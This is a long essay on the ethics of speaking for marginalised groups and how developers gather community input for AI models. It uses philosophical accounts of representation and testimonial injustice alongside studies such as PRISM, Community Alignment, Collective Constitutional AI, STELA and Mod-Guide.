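In reply to Alcoff, an African feminist scholar argued that the academy operates like a colonial administration, with its own district officers, court clerks and "natives". Alcoff had contrasted the two, saying that the right to speak for others goes unquestioned in colonial administration but causes growing unease in activism and the academy. The only difference the scholar saw was that colonial administrators display their hierarchy comfortably, while academics are sometimes uncomfortable with theirs. She also complained that feminists swing between total involvement and complete withdrawal, and wanted a way to combine closeness with distance.

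Alcoff rejects both extremes, so the complaint about them applies better to the wider debate than to her. The comparison with colonial administration is more damaging, because it shows that unease about speaking for others is weak evidence of change. A company can publish its concerns about speaking for marginalised people at length without giving any of those people the power to overrule it.

### Why a group may need someone to speak for it

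Alcoff concentrates on what speakers do to the people they speak for. Miranda Fricker (2007), in *Testimonial Injustice*, helps to explain why those people may not be heard when they speak for themselves. Testimonial injustice occurs when prejudice leads a hearer to give a speaker less credibility than they deserve. In Fricker's example, from the screenplay of *The Talented Mr Ripley*, Marge Sherwood rightly suspects that Tom Ripley has murdered her fiancé. The fiancé's father dismisses her by saying, "there's female intuition, and then there are facts." He may mean well, and the stereotype can silence her even if neither of them believes it, as long as both know it.

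Prejudice can also keep someone from being asked at all, which Fricker calls "pre-emptive" testimonial injustice in Fricker and Law's *Think Interview* (2023). The absence of many groups from AI training data only partly resembles this, because on Fricker's definition prejudice has to be the cause. A developer commits testimonial injustice if it leaves out a language because it assumes the farmers who speak it have nothing to say about chatbots. If the developer just can't afford translators, it isn't committing testimonial injustice, though it may still be treating the language's speakers unfairly.

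Hermeneutical injustice happens when people cannot make an experience understood because their group has had too little part in forming shared concepts. Sometimes they lack the concepts themselves, and the experience may be unclear even to them. In other cases their community has long had the right concepts, but employers or the police do not share them and, as Fricker remarks, "may like it that way". She gives the example of a new father at a "mother-and-babies" group, whose organisers assume that anyone looking after a baby is a woman. This may be a one-off for a man with advantages elsewhere, but a trans father at the same group is likely to meet similar gaps in understanding at school, at work and in hospital.

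The two injustices require different kinds of help. If officials won't believe a group's members, an outsider they do believe may get the message through, though the officials will remain as prejudiced as before. If officials lack the group's concepts, the outsider may lack them too. Suppose a rater must mark a chatbot's reply "helpful" or "harmful", but she objects that it names a dead person whom her community does not name. The form can't record that objection, and a spokesperson who thinks only in terms of help and harm would also fail to convey it.

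### How an audience makes a representative

Alcoff's questions are mainly for speakers, while the philosopher Wendy Salkin starts with their listeners in *Speaking for Others* (2024). Salkin studies informal political representatives, people or groups who speak or act for others on public matters without being chosen by an election or other regular procedure. Her examples include Martin Luther King Jr., Greta Thunberg and a neighbour who speaks at a city council meeting.

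Salkin argues that an audience makes someone a representative by treating them as one, which she calls audience conferral. The audience may attribute a person's statements to the group, regard the person as a credible source on its members' values, rely on their word when working out what the members want, or invite them to stand in for the group at a meeting. People do these things every day without thinking about representation. Different audiences, including President Theodore Roosevelt and the scholar W. E. B. Du Bois, treated the Black educator Booker T. Washington as speaking for Black Americans. Du Bois was one of Washington's best-known critics, so an audience can confer the role on someone it disagrees with.

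A person is an informal representative only for a particular audience and setting. They can become one without the group's permission and without intending to. Salkin (2021), in *The Conscription of Informal Political Representatives*, discusses people who take on the role unwillingly or unknowingly. But an authorized representative has more discretion over how to represent the group and can sometimes criticise members who don't keep a commitment made in their name. Only an authorized representative can make concessions for the group.

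Sceptics object that unelected representatives are unauthorized and unaccountable, and can themselves be oppressive. Salkin takes these dangers seriously, but argues in *Democracy within, justice without* (Salkin, 2021) that informal representation can be vital to oppressed groups because it gives them at least some say in what happens to them. She concludes that it is permissible if the representative accepts two sets of duties.

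"Democracy within" duties require representatives to consult the group's members, be transparent with them, welcome their criticism and tolerate their dissent. "Justice without" duties concern how representatives advance the group's aims, and require them to use their influence against the oppression or marginalization its members face. The two kinds of duty sometimes conflict. For example, a representative who openly reports a community's internal disputes may give its opponents an excuse to ignore its demands.

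How demanding the duties are depends on how much influence the representative has, whether they knew or should have known about their role, how willing they were to take it on, and their other ties to the group. On Salkin's account, the role is very easy to acquire and hard to perform well. Some people will find it unfair to owe duties because of what strangers chose to believe about them, but this objection is weak when the representative sought the audience's trust.

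### A model said to reflect a group's values

These accounts concern people who speak, so they have to be extended somewhat to cover a published AI model. Suppose a company interviews 200 herders in northern Kenya, trains a language model on the transcripts and releases it with the claim that it "reflects pastoralist values". An aid agency preparing for a drought then asks the model whether herders would prefer cash or animal feed.

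On Salkin's account, the agency makes the model a representative of the herders when it relies on the model's answer. The company invited the agency to do so by choosing that label. The herders didn't give the model this role, and even the 200 who gave interviews didn't agree, by doing so, to let a model speak for them. If a student uses the same model to practise interviewing, the model represents nobody, because the student isn't treating its answers as evidence of what herders want.

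The model can't call a meeting with the herders or answer to them for a mistake, so the duties have to fall on people. Most fall on the company, because it chose the interviewees and the label and could foresee that agencies would use the model this way. A disclaimer that the model "does not speak for any community" would not end the role if agencies kept relying on the model's answers, so the company would have to check whether they did.

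The democracy-within duties would require the company to consult the herders about the model's release as well as their values, and to tell them who uses the model and for what. The herders would also need a way to criticise the model's answers in their own languages. If the interviewees were divided over cash and feed, the model should report the division, because a single confident answer would hide the dissent that Salkin asks representatives to tolerate. The justice-without duties go further and would require the company to object publicly if the agency used an answer from the model as an excuse to cut relief, even at the risk of losing a customer.

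Authorization matters most in negotiations. The agency might ask whether herders would give up a dry-season well in return for a clinic. The model could report what the interviewees said about wells. But if the herders haven't authorized the model to speak for them, the agency would be wrong to treat a "yes" from it as their agreement. In that case, the company should prevent the model from agreeing to terms on the herders' behalf and tell the agency to negotiate with the herders themselves.

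Salkin says that an audience should treat someone as a group's representative only if the person is willing and the audience can reasonably believe that they know enough. The group must also have authorized the person, or be likely to do so if asked, and the audience must have rebutted any existing presumption against treating them as a representative. Relying on authorization the group would give is the weakest part of this test, because a company that wants to release a model can easily persuade itself that the group would approve. Guesses about consent deserve little weight when the company could have asked, and none when the group has refused.

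Salkin is stricter when a group's oppressors claimed that it could not govern itself, as colonial rulers often did. She sees a strong presumption against outsiders speaking for such a group without deferring to it. An outsider can overcome this presumption only by having the group's authorization and staying in active conversation with its members, so a company that has only old transcripts does not qualify, even if its engineers are experts.

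Even an accurate model could harm the herders in the way Native writers said Cameron's books harmed them. The model is cheaper than a meeting and answers immediately, so the agency may stop inviting herders. Fricker observes that prejudice can give a speaker too much credibility as well as too little, and officials might trust a fluent model in English over a herder who disagrees with it through an interpreter. The effects also depend on who uses the model, so a company that had good reasons for letting the aid agency use it would have to reconsider if a land registry started using it to rank grazing claims.

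### When silence is worse

If the company drops the project, the agency can still use a general-purpose chatbot to represent the herders. The chatbot will answer from whatever its training text contains about herders, much of it probably written by outsiders. As Alcoff points out, declining to speak for others leaves the dominant account in place, so the company should compare its model with whatever the agency would use instead.

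That comparison is also a convenient excuse, since almost any careful portrait is better than a careless one. An outsider has a strong case for speaking when a decision will go ahead anyway, the group's members can't reach the people making it in time, and the outsider has good evidence for a limited claim. Someone who knows that families in the north are running out of food should tell the agency, even if no one has authorized them to. As Chibber's argument about universal interests implies, they don't need a model of the herders' values to do that.

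Salkin describes five situations that can favour a representative from outside the group. Members may be shut out of the place where the decision is made, or speaking may burden them unreasonably. They may ask for an outsider. Revealing their membership may also be dangerous. A gay man in a country that imprisons gay people can't safely testify about how a moderation system treats his posts, but an outsider could present his testimony without naming him. Finally, the audience may discount what members say. Using an outsider to get round this prejudice is uncomfortable, because it can reinforce officials' belief that outsiders are the people to ask. Salkin regards all five as strong reasons that other considerations can outweigh.

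None of these reasons favours a model over a human spokesperson. The company could pay for several herders and an interpreter to attend the agency's meeting, or pass on statements from interviewees who agreed to have them shared. Both options are closer to the dialogue Alcoff prefers, and let the agency ask follow-up questions to someone who will live with the decision. So a developer who shows that staying silent would be wrong still has to show why the group needs a model.

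### Questions to answer before going further

A developer should be able to answer the following questions before it pays for interviews or training.

1. **Which decision will the claim about the group affect, and who will make it?** Without at least one likely user in mind, the developer can't judge the effects of speaking. It should also ask whether the project exists mainly because the developer wants to build it.
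2. **Has the group refused, or does it already have a spokesperson it accepts?** A refusal is a reason to stop. If there is a spokesperson, the developer should approach that person before building a substitute.
3. **Why aren't the members speaking to the decision-maker themselves?** If nobody has asked them, somebody should. If officials don't believe or understand them, the developer needs to explain how its project would avoid repeating the problem.
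4. **What will the decision-maker rely on if the developer does nothing?** The answer may be a worse model, a competent local organisation or no information at all.
5. **Who could authorize the developer, and to do what?** Permission to record someone's views doesn't include permission to bargain for them. Since people not yet born can't authorize anyone, claims about them should stay close to interests they will almost certainly have.
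6. **What could a member do to get the claim corrected or withdrawn?** If the answer is nothing, the developer may still have reason to study the group, but it shouldn't release a model that others will take for the group's voice.

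## Asking members of the group directly

If a group's members are alive, reachable and willing to answer, a developer should ask them before building anything that answers for them. The developer has to decide whom to recruit, what language to use, how much to pay, what to ask and how to turn the answers into training data. Each decision can exclude people or opinions that the developer meant to include, and the exclusion is often not visible in the finished dataset.

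### Recruitment, language and pay

Most projects recruit through companies that keep pools of people who do paid tasks online. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, used one of these, Prolific, to recruit 1,500 people born in 75 countries. Prolific's workers are mostly in Europe and North America, so the researchers ran 33 separate country studies with quotas to balance the world's regions. They could match participants to the census on age, ethnicity and gender only in Britain and the United States. Everyone had to speak English, and the sample still leaned towards White, Western and educated people.

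*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* describes a larger effort, Meta's Community Alignment dataset. In two rounds in 2025, a data-labelling company hired raters in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. They worked in English, French, Italian, Portuguese or Hindi, and 66% of their 233,319 comparisons were not in English, compared with 1% in PRISM. But the instructions were in English, and raters had to explain their choices in English so that managers could check their work. The company therefore screened out people who knew no English, including many who could have judged replies in Hindi or Portuguese well.

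PRISM paid £9 an hour, while Community Alignment paid between $28 and $90, depending on the rater's country and education. Education is an odd basis for paying people for their opinions, since a graduate's preferences are no better evidence of what a country values than a farm worker's. Kirk and colleagues point out that raters don't usually share in the profits from the systems they help train, and call this kind of participation "thin".

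Some projects also screen for familiarity with AI. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes a project in which Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked 1,002 American adults to help write rules for a chatbot. The sample matched the population on age, gender, income and region, but not race, which the recruitment company's tools did not cover. The researchers turned away anyone who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it with family or friends, because pilots without this filter had produced poor data. They assumed that this would not bias the sample much, although only 58% of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT in March 2023. For communities with little exposure to AI, they recommend spending more time explaining the technology, which would allow the kind of people they turned away to take part.

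### What people are asked

Many projects ask people which answers they like. PRISM's participants held six conversations with chatbots: two about anything they chose, two about something that reflected their values and two about something controversial where they lived. Up to four models answered each opening message, and participants rated every reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", with no guidelines on what made a reply good. The project collected 68,371 scores from 8,011 conversations with 21 models, and linked each score to a profile of the person who gave it.

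Kirk and colleagues used these profiles to simulate what happens when one group picks a chatbot for everybody. They drew groups from the US sample, found the model each group rated highest, and measured how much other people liked it. When 100 men chose, the population tended to be less satisfied than when a representative group of 100 people chose. When 100 White people chose, average satisfaction seemed to rise, but it fell among people who weren't White. A developer who tracked only the average would have counted this as an improvement. Even the most popular model had only a 45% chance of being a participant's first choice among the models on offer, so no model could have pleased everyone.

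People may also reward different qualities from those they say they value. Before the conversations, PRISM's participants rated the importance of qualities such as factuality and creativity. These ratings correlated only weakly with the qualities they later gave as reasons for choosing a reply, though the task's design may partly explain this. A developer who asks people for principles can therefore reach different conclusions about their values from one who asks the same people to rate replies.

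People answering with a slider can't hear one another's reasons. *STELA* (Bergman, Marchal and colleagues, 2024) held eight online focus groups with 44 people in the United States, two groups each for women, Latino, African American and Southeast Asian participants. Google DeepMind, which ran the study, paid them $75 an hour. Participants rated short exchanges between a user and a chatbot, discussed them for 90 minutes with a professional moderator, and then rated them again. In one exchange, a user from rural Southeast Asia asks about a scholarship, and the chatbot says that five years as a software engineer mean the user is "no longer considered underprivileged". One participant worried that such an answer could put someone off higher education.

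The researchers turned comments like this into 38 rules, and outside experts checked the rules against what participants had said. For example, a complaint that a reply "came off as judgmental and mean" became a rule against being rude or judgemental. When the researchers sorted the rules by topic, 21% of the entries concerned impartiality. That topic was absent from the published rules for Anthropic's Claude and Meta's Llama 2 and made up 4% of those for DeepMind's Sparrow. The developers' rules put much more weight on avoiding harm.

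The contrast is suggestive, but the choice of conversations probably contributed to it. The researchers took themes from experts on online abuse, generated hundreds of conversations with a language model and picked ones that seemed ambiguous, leaving out the most toxic. Participants who saw few plainly harmful replies had less reason to ask for rules against harm. The conversations were also about offensive speech towards the participants' own groups, so their silence on privacy and the long-term risks of AI doesn't show indifference.

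*CALMA* (2025), a paper on finding the values that matter in a particular context, distinguishes asking people which values a system should consider from asking where it should stand on values already picked for them. STELA asked which values mattered, but mostly within themes the researchers had set. They did ask the first group from each community what was missing, and used the replies to prepare the second session.

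### Candidate answers that are too alike

People's choices between answers can reveal a disagreement only if the answers differ on it. Suppose someone tells a chatbot, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one. If all the candidate replies are secular, a religious rater can only pick the best of them, and a reward model trained on that choice gets no evidence that the rater wanted a religious reply. The main technical finding of *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* is that candidate replies are often too alike to reveal such disagreements.

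Developers usually produce candidate replies by running a model several times on the same request. Raising a setting called temperature makes the model's choice of words more random, but different words can express the same values. If a model gives a religious reply 4% of the time, four independent runs have only a 15% chance of including at least one (1 − 0.96⁴). A 60% chance would take more than 20 replies per request, far more than a rater would want to read.

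The researchers first measured how much people differ. The polling company YouGov surveyed 15,000 people, 3,000 in each of the five countries. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday requests, such as "Help me talk to my mom", and picked one of four replies to each. One was the default reply from Meta's Llama 3.3 model. The other three took opposite sides, or a balanced position, on some dimension of values.

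The main analysis used two dimensions that political scientists had derived from the World Values Survey. The first runs from traditional values, such as religion and deference to authority, to secular-rational values. The second runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values. The researchers then had 21 models answer the same requests in their own words, and used GPT-4o to judge which values the answers expressed. On replies with known labels, GPT-4o was right 80–91% of the time.

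People in every country varied widely on both dimensions, and the five national patterns were similar. Country was therefore a poor predictor of which replies a person would prefer to these everyday requests. The models varied far less. In English, nearly all of them gave replies that leaned towards secular-rational and self-expression values, a range that matched only 41% of people's preferences. In Hindi, some models' replies shifted towards traditional and survival values.

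The 41% figure probably understates how popular the models were. The main analysis left out every case in which someone chose Llama's default reply, because that reply usually gave one side of a dimension an extra option. But people chose the default often, from 35% of the time in India to 61% in the United States, so it suited Americans better than Indians.

Negatively correlated sampling deliberately varies the candidate replies by making a reply less likely to join a set that already contains a similar one. The researchers did this by asking a model for four replies at once that "represent diverse values". Averaged across models, the share of four-reply sets with at least one traditional reply rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with at least one reply reflecting survival values rose from 30% to 53%.

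To test whether this helps training, the researchers took the opening requests from PRISM and built three sets of candidates. GPT-4o simulated a rater who always favoured one value, and the researchers trained models on its choices. The table gives results for a small Llama model trained with direct preference optimization, which learns from comparisons without a separate reward model. Each figure is the share of head-to-head comparisons in which the trained model expressed the target value better than the original did, so 50% means training had no effect.

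| Target value | Ordinary samples, one model | Ordinary samples, 21 models | Negatively correlated, one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 53% | 53% | 70% |
| Traditional | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Self-expression | 68% | 63% | 96% |
| Survival | 51% | 62% | 81% |

Using 21 models helped little because they shared the same habits. Other training methods gave broadly similar results, with exceptions. When the researchers showed the small model ten examples of survival-oriented replies without retraining it, the negatively correlated set did worse than PRISM's original replies (43% against 49%).

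The experiment is strong evidence that ordinary candidate replies hide differences between people, because even a rater with one fixed preference couldn't express it by choosing among them. The evidence for the remedy is weaker, as the researchers acknowledge, because they tested only these two dimensions and used no human raters. Asking the model for diverse values is also unlikely to produce a community's view if that view appears nowhere in the training text. In a smaller preliminary study, with about 200 people per country, the researchers let participants write the replies they wanted. This avoids the problem, but someone then has to read and classify the replies.

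For Community Alignment itself, human raters started each conversation by choosing among three negatively correlated replies and one default, and saw only negatively correlated replies after that. The median rater completed 26 conversations, compared with 6 in PRISM, and explained their choices in 44% of comparisons. At least ten people rated each of 2,582 requests, so researchers can see how people divide over the same replies. They can also follow each rater across requests, which helps distinguish a group with firm views from a population that leans mildly one way.

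### From public input to rules for a model

Developers can train a reward model directly on comparisons, but they have to interpret statements of principle before a model can learn from them. Huang and colleagues collected such statements on Polis, an online platform where people vote on one another's statements and add their own. Participants cast 38,252 votes and proposed 1,127 statements. Moderators removed duplicates, nonsense, abuse and statements about things a constitution could not change, leaving 275. For example, they removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model had no way to report anything.

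Polis then sorted participants into two groups by how they voted. A statement's score was the estimated share of one group that agreed with it, multiplied by the estimated share of the other. A statement with 95% support in one group and 40% in the other would score only 0.38, so a statement needed support from both groups to score highly. The researchers kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution. This put the cut-off score at 0.723.

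*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this process still involves a kind of majority rule. The formula protects a minority only if its members vote alike on enough statements to form an opinion group. Suppose a community makes up 14% of each group and unanimously rejects a statement that everyone else supports. The statement scores 0.86 × 0.86, or 0.74, and goes into the constitution.

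The researchers reworded the statements as instructions, so that "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". They then trained one model on the public constitution and an otherwise identical model on Anthropic's. About half the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped, but the public one put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. The model trained on it showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test and did about as well as the other model in language and mathematics. But the researchers had no direct measure of whether this model followed the public's principles. It also reflected the opinions of every US political group slightly less well than the other model did, probably because it declined more political questions.

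Few people will vote on hundreds of statements, so projects that collect such votes have many gaps in their data. *Chain of Alignment* (2024), which developed rules for chatbots from discussions with a representative US sample, used a model to predict the missing votes and counted them as public opinion along with the real ones.

AI companies have since consulted people in more countries while keeping the final decision for themselves. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked replies to sensitive requests. About a third lived in the United States, and all had to read English, though they could explain their choices in their own language. OpenAI wrote three of the four replies to each request to reflect different opinions. A model also ranked the replies by OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's published description of how its models should behave,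 and its rankings matched the participants' about 80% of the time. Most disagreements were about political or sexual content and conspiracy theories.

Researchers and an automated system used these disagreements to propose changes to the Spec, and internal reviewers adopted some, postponed others and set the rest aside. OpenAI acknowledges that it didn't check the final proposals with participants, and that how the ranking model interprets the Spec affects the results. OpenAI says in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it is still investing in this kind of public feedback.

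The Collective Intelligence Project has consulted more people through its Global Dialogues. Its *Democracy and AI* reports that it held six in 2025, with over 10,000 participants in more than 70 countries. The project uses AI to translate and to guide discussion, looks for positions that people on different sides can accept, and publishes the data for anyone to use. If participants were spread evenly, each country would have about 140 over the year, and a minority that makes up 5% of its country would have only about seven. Dialogues on this scale can reveal concerns that many countries share, but they provide little information about most minorities.

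### Two minorities in Bangladesh

*Mod-Guide* (Das, Alam and colleagues, 2026) started instead with what Hindus and Chakma people in Bangladesh found hurtful online. Hindus are the country's largest religious minority, and the Chakma are its largest Indigenous ethnic minority. The researchers were interested in posts that contain no obvious slur but dismiss a community's beliefs or way of life, because moderators and members of the majority often see nothing wrong with them.

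The researchers recruited 11 Hindus and 11 Chakma through personal contacts, Facebook advertisements, earlier studies and the administrators of community groups. Most of the Hindus came from disadvantaged castes, which reduced the risk that an upper-caste view of Hinduism would stand for the whole community. For a month in late 2024, the Hindu participants used a private Facebook group and the Chakma participants a private WhatsApp group to share posts that had hurt them and explain why, citing scripture, rights documents and their own experience. The two groups produced 132 examples with explanations, 53 about Hindus and 79 about the Chakma.

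When someone submits a post to Mod-Guide, the software searches the collection of explanations for similar passages and gives them to GPT-4, which writes feedback in Bengali and can do so as a teacher, mediator, judge or one of two other roles. The researchers kept the explanations in a separate file and did not train a model on them, so they can add or correct explanations without retraining.

An expert from each community reviewed GPT-4's feedback on ten posts, with and without the explanations. One post told people who wanted the army out of the Chittagong Hill Tracts, where the Chakma mainly live, that they didn't know how little they knew. GPT-4 found nothing insensitive in this post without the explanations but called it dismissive with them, which the Chakma expert considered more accurate. Another post called ethnic minorities by a term they find offensive and used sexual slang aimed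 at Indigenous women. GPT-4 objected to the term but missed the sexual abuse, with or without the explanations.

One of the paper's examples shows how a system can have a community's explanation and still overlook a possible threat. A Muslim user mocked people guarding Hindu temples and invited readers to call if the idols needed breaking. Mod-Guide replied that the post dismissed the protection of idols and implied disrespect, and recommended wording that promoted mutual respect. It didn't mention the offer to break the idols. Hindus in Bangladesh have faced repeated mob violence, so they could reasonably take the post as a threat. Calling it disrespect is the kind of stock explanation Spivak warned about.

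There is little evidence that the explanations improve moderation. The test posts came from the same collection that GPT-4 could search, so we don't know how it would handle a post that nobody had explained. A trial with 15 users tested which of the five roles they found most useful, not whether the explanations helped. Members of the ethnic majority and of Indigenous groups preferred different roles, but the sample was very small. None of the eight authors was Chakma, and they converted the whole collection into Bengali, the majority's language. Even so, participants chose which posts to discuss and gave their own reasons, so they had more control over the questions than people in the larger projects did.

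### People and ideas that still go missing

All these projects depended on people who were already online. Even Mod-Guide's participants all had Facebook or WhatsApp accounts. Community Alignment narrowed its reach further by aiming to match each country's generative AI users rather than its whole population. This makes sense for a company that wants to please its customers, but it leaves out people who don't use AI but are affected by it, such as someone whose benefit claim an AI system assesses. Raters over 55 often needed help by video call to use the software, and they made up only 4% of the Indian sample.

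The Indian raters were also 69% male, and about 82% were graduates, though most Indian adults have no degree. The researchers published a smaller Indian subset balanced on age, gender and ethnicity, and warned users not to treat it as fully representative. About 74% of that subset were still graduates. A developer who checked only the balanced traits would conclude that the sample resembled India's population, when it consisted mostly of educated people who knew some English. Weighting can make the less educated raters count for more, but it can't add the people whom the English requirement excluded.

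Broad categories can also hide gaps. France and Italy have little official data on ethnicity, so the researchers balanced those samples by immigration status or nationality. In India they used "Indo-Aryan", "Dravidian" and "Other", which do not distinguish people by caste or religion. Only about two of the 703 Brazilian raters (0.3%) were Indigenous, too few to show what Brazil's Indigenous peoples value or how those peoples differ. Recruiters also rely on what people say about themselves, so some raters may be answering for a group they do not belong to.

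Translation can carry assumptions from one country to another. For Community Alignment, a Llama model generated 1,146 shared requests in English, and professional translators put them into the other languages. For the YouGov survey, the researchers removed a few requests that made no sense abroad, such as one about the SAT, an American university entrance test. The researchers had told the Llama model to avoid subjects such as politics, health and human rights. Raters could raise these subjects in their own requests, but the requests that many people rated, which are best for studying disagreement, leave out much of what divides people.

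Other imported ideas are harder to notice because they translate easily. The definition of "survival values" that the researchers gave GPT-4 links a concern for economic and physical security to ethnocentrism and low tolerance. Someone who prefers advice about steady work because their family depends on their wages moves towards the survival end of the scale without expressing any intolerance. Their written reasons could reveal the mistake and lead to a correction, but only if they can write in a language they know well and the researchers are willing to change the scale.

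Community members can also help choose the categories. In the Samiksha project, described in *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (2025), community members and practitioners jointly created the categories for evaluating health chatbots. This lets people reject a question before thousands of others have answered it.

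## Appointing people to stand in for the group

Developers who can't survey a group, or can reach only a few of its members, often ask someone to answer for the whole group. They may choose a member they consider typical, an advocate or organisation that campaigns for the group, or a carer who knows one of its members well. Some governments appoint officials to speak for future generations. An outsider can also try to imagine what the group would say. A typical member knows her own life, an advocate has heard many members' complaints, and a carer knows one person's habits, so they are likely to make different mistakes.

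### Stand-ins in AI projects

Delgado, Madaio and colleagues (2023), in *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, reviewed 80 papers on AI projects that reported involving affected people in the design, and interviewed 12 of the researchers behind them. Some of these projects used proxies in place of the affected people. In one educational project, teachers played the part of children to help design a robot's behaviour. Another team used trained actors as patients while developing a health counselling chatbot, and one interviewee relied on policymakers to summarize what users were saying. In other cases, user research specialists talked to the affected people on the engineers' behalf, and one technical researcher "hardly got to talk to them at all".

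Project leads chose the participants in 74 of the 80 projects, and only six projects used established relationships with a community to help decide whom to involve. Leads often took people who volunteered or were easy to contact. One interviewee recruited colleagues from the same technology company who shared a background with the intended users, but admitted they were unusual in other ways. Another, whose system allocated resources, regretted that the team had left out the people it most wanted to benefit.

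Choosing stand-ins by convenience tends to miss the most marginalised people, because a stand-in has to be someone the team knows, who has free time and can talk easily with researchers. A colleague who grew up poor remembers poverty, but she now has a salary and a job in technology. She differs from people who are still poor in the same ways that make them hard to recruit. The projects also gave people few chances to correct such mistakes. Of the 68 that collected preferences or values through methods such as interviews and surveys, 57 consulted people only once.

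### When the stand-in should be a member

The political theorist Jane Mansbridge calls it "surrogate representation" when legislators represent people outside their own districts. In *Should Blacks Represent Blacks and Women Represent Women?* (Mansbridge, 1999), she gives the example of Mickey Leland, a Black congressman from Texas whose district administrator said he had to serve as the Black congressman for the entire Southwest. Most of the people who relied on Leland could not vote him in or out. An absent population is in a similar position when a developer chooses who will speak for it.

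Mansbridge identifies four situations in which such a representative should share the experiences of the people represented, even if this has some drawbacks. In the first two, a member of the group is likely to represent its interests better, either because a history of domination has made the group distrust outsiders or because its interests are "uncrystallized", meaning that the issues are so new that parties and candidates have not taken positions on them. In the other two, others have long treated the group as unfit to rule, or past discrimination has left its members doubting that the government is legitimate. A member's presence then has value even if an outsider would vote the same way.

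Mansbridge's example of distrust is the Equal Rights Amendment, a proposed guarantee of women's rights in the US constitution. In 1970 Birch Bayh, arguably its most sympathetic supporter in the Senate, suggested wording based on the existing guarantee of racial equality. The amendment's campaigners rejected this as too weak. They distrusted Bayh, and his young male aide reportedly called them hysterical. Mansbridge thinks Bayh's wording would have cleared up an uncertainty that later helped defeat the amendment, and that a female senator might have persuaded the campaigners to accept it. Nobody can test that claim, but the case shows how a stand-in with the right aims can fail because the group won't speak frankly to him.

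Uncrystallized interests are especially relevant to AI because few communities have discussed how a chatbot should behave, so a stand-in will have to react to questions on which the group has no agreed position. In 1993 Carol Moseley-Braun, then the only Black US senator, noticed that an amendment to an unrelated bill would renew a patent on a design featuring the Confederate flag. None of her constituents had raised the issue, but she persuaded enough senators to change their votes to defeat the amendment. A developer would benefit from having someone that alert involved in drafting questions and rules, before anything is put to a vote.

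Mansbridge thinks outsiders can represent a group well enough when its interests are already clear and the task is to give those interests their proper weight. For example, a right-handed politician will vote for left-handers' interests if they can punish him at the next election. This is less reassuring for AI projects, because an absent population usually can't punish its stand-in.

One member of a group is enough in principle to introduce its perspective into a discussion. Mansbridge wants several because members develop ideas together, disagree with one another and find it easier to voice unpopular views in company. Choosing a single woman to speak for women also encourages essentialism by suggesting that any woman would do. Members of a group aren't necessarily committed to acting for it. In the early 1970s, the New Hampshire legislature had more women than any other in the country,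 but most of them did not see themselves as acting for women.

The evidence on communication also differs between groups. Black Americans were more likely to contact their representative if that person was Black, but a similar study found no such effect for women. Mansbridge concludes that a group has more need of a representative from within the group when the gap in communication is larger. *"A Contingent 'Yes'" Revisited* (Mansbridge, 2023) makes an exception for treaties that guarantee Indigenous peoples their own representatives. Where such a treaty applies, a developer or government shouldn't consider whether an outsider might do the job better.

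### Members who never agreed to represent anyone

A group member who joins a project may find that others treat her opinions as the whole group's. Townsend and Lupin (2021), in *Representation and Epistemic Violence*, argue that this wrongs both the individual and the group. They discuss Elizabeth Ganter's interviews with Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander civil servants in Australia. One, whom Ganter calls Jay, told colleagues that he did not represent Aboriginal people and that they should ask Aboriginal people directly. They kept treating his views as the Indigenous perspective, so he began to respond with a blank face. Another, Bob, suspected that his department wanted Aboriginal staff so that it could sound as if it had consulted Aboriginal people.

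Townsend and Lupin set three conditions for speaking for a group. The group must authorize the speaker, though it can do this informally by not objecting when someone takes on the role. The speaker must intend to speak for the group, and the audience must recognize that the words are the group's. When all three conditions hold, the speaker's promises bind the group. Jay's colleagues treated him as speaking for Aboriginal people, but he had neither their authority nor the intention to speak for them, so they had not spoken through him. He also lost the chance to speak for himself, because anything he said would count as somebody else's opinion.

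Whole communities can lose their say in the same way. REDD+, an international programme to reduce deforestation, requires the full participation of Indigenous peoples and local communities. In Uganda, the organisations running the consultation divided people into categories such as bricklayers, charcoal dealers and timber traders, then invited "representatives" who had no mandate. In Nigeria, organisers invited a few villagers they considered typical. These villagers could have told them a good deal about village life, but the organisers counted their attendance as consulting the communities. Townsend and Lupin suspect that the organisers assumed the communities were so uniform that any member could speak for the rest, though they concede this is hard to prove.

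Townsend and Lupin's account conflicts with Salkin's view that an audience can make someone a representative without that person's knowledge. They object that this gives audiences too much power, since an official could obtain a community's consent by dealing only with members willing to give it. But Salkin also holds that only an authorized representative can make concessions, so the official would not have obtained valid consent on her view either. Her account better explains how much influence Jay had over his colleagues, while Townsend and Lupin's better explains why nothing he said could commit Aboriginal people to a policy.

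A developer could repeat the Nigerian mistake by hiring three Chakma raters and publishing the results as "Chakma values". Some of the raters might soften honest criticism of their community if they knew that strangers would read it as an admission by the whole community.

### Carers speaking for autistic people

Carers have often spoken for people who others assumed could not speak for themselves. In the mid-twentieth century, Bruno Bettelheim and other experts blamed autism on cold parents. Parents organised against this theory, founding what became Britain's National Autistic Society in 1962 and an American counterpart in 1965. They campaigned for schooling and research, and for decades the public heard about autism mainly from parents and professionals.

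Autistic adults began to organise in the 1990s. In "Don't Mourn for Us" (1993), the activist Jim Sinclair told parents that wishing their child did not have autism amounted to wishing for a different child. In 2007 New York University's Child Study Center published advertisements written as ransom notes from "autism" for a kidnapped son. Autistic campaigners led protests, and the centre withdrew them within weeks. The grandparents of an autistic boy founded the charity Autism Speaks in 2005, but it did not appoint its first openly autistic board members until 2015.

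Some parents reply that an adult who has the same diagnosis as their child, but who writes essays and sits on boards, cannot represent a child who doesn't speak and needs constant care. The parent shares the child's daily life but may not know what it is like to have the diagnosis, so a developer who consulted only one of them would miss something important, and even together they can't be sure what the child would say.

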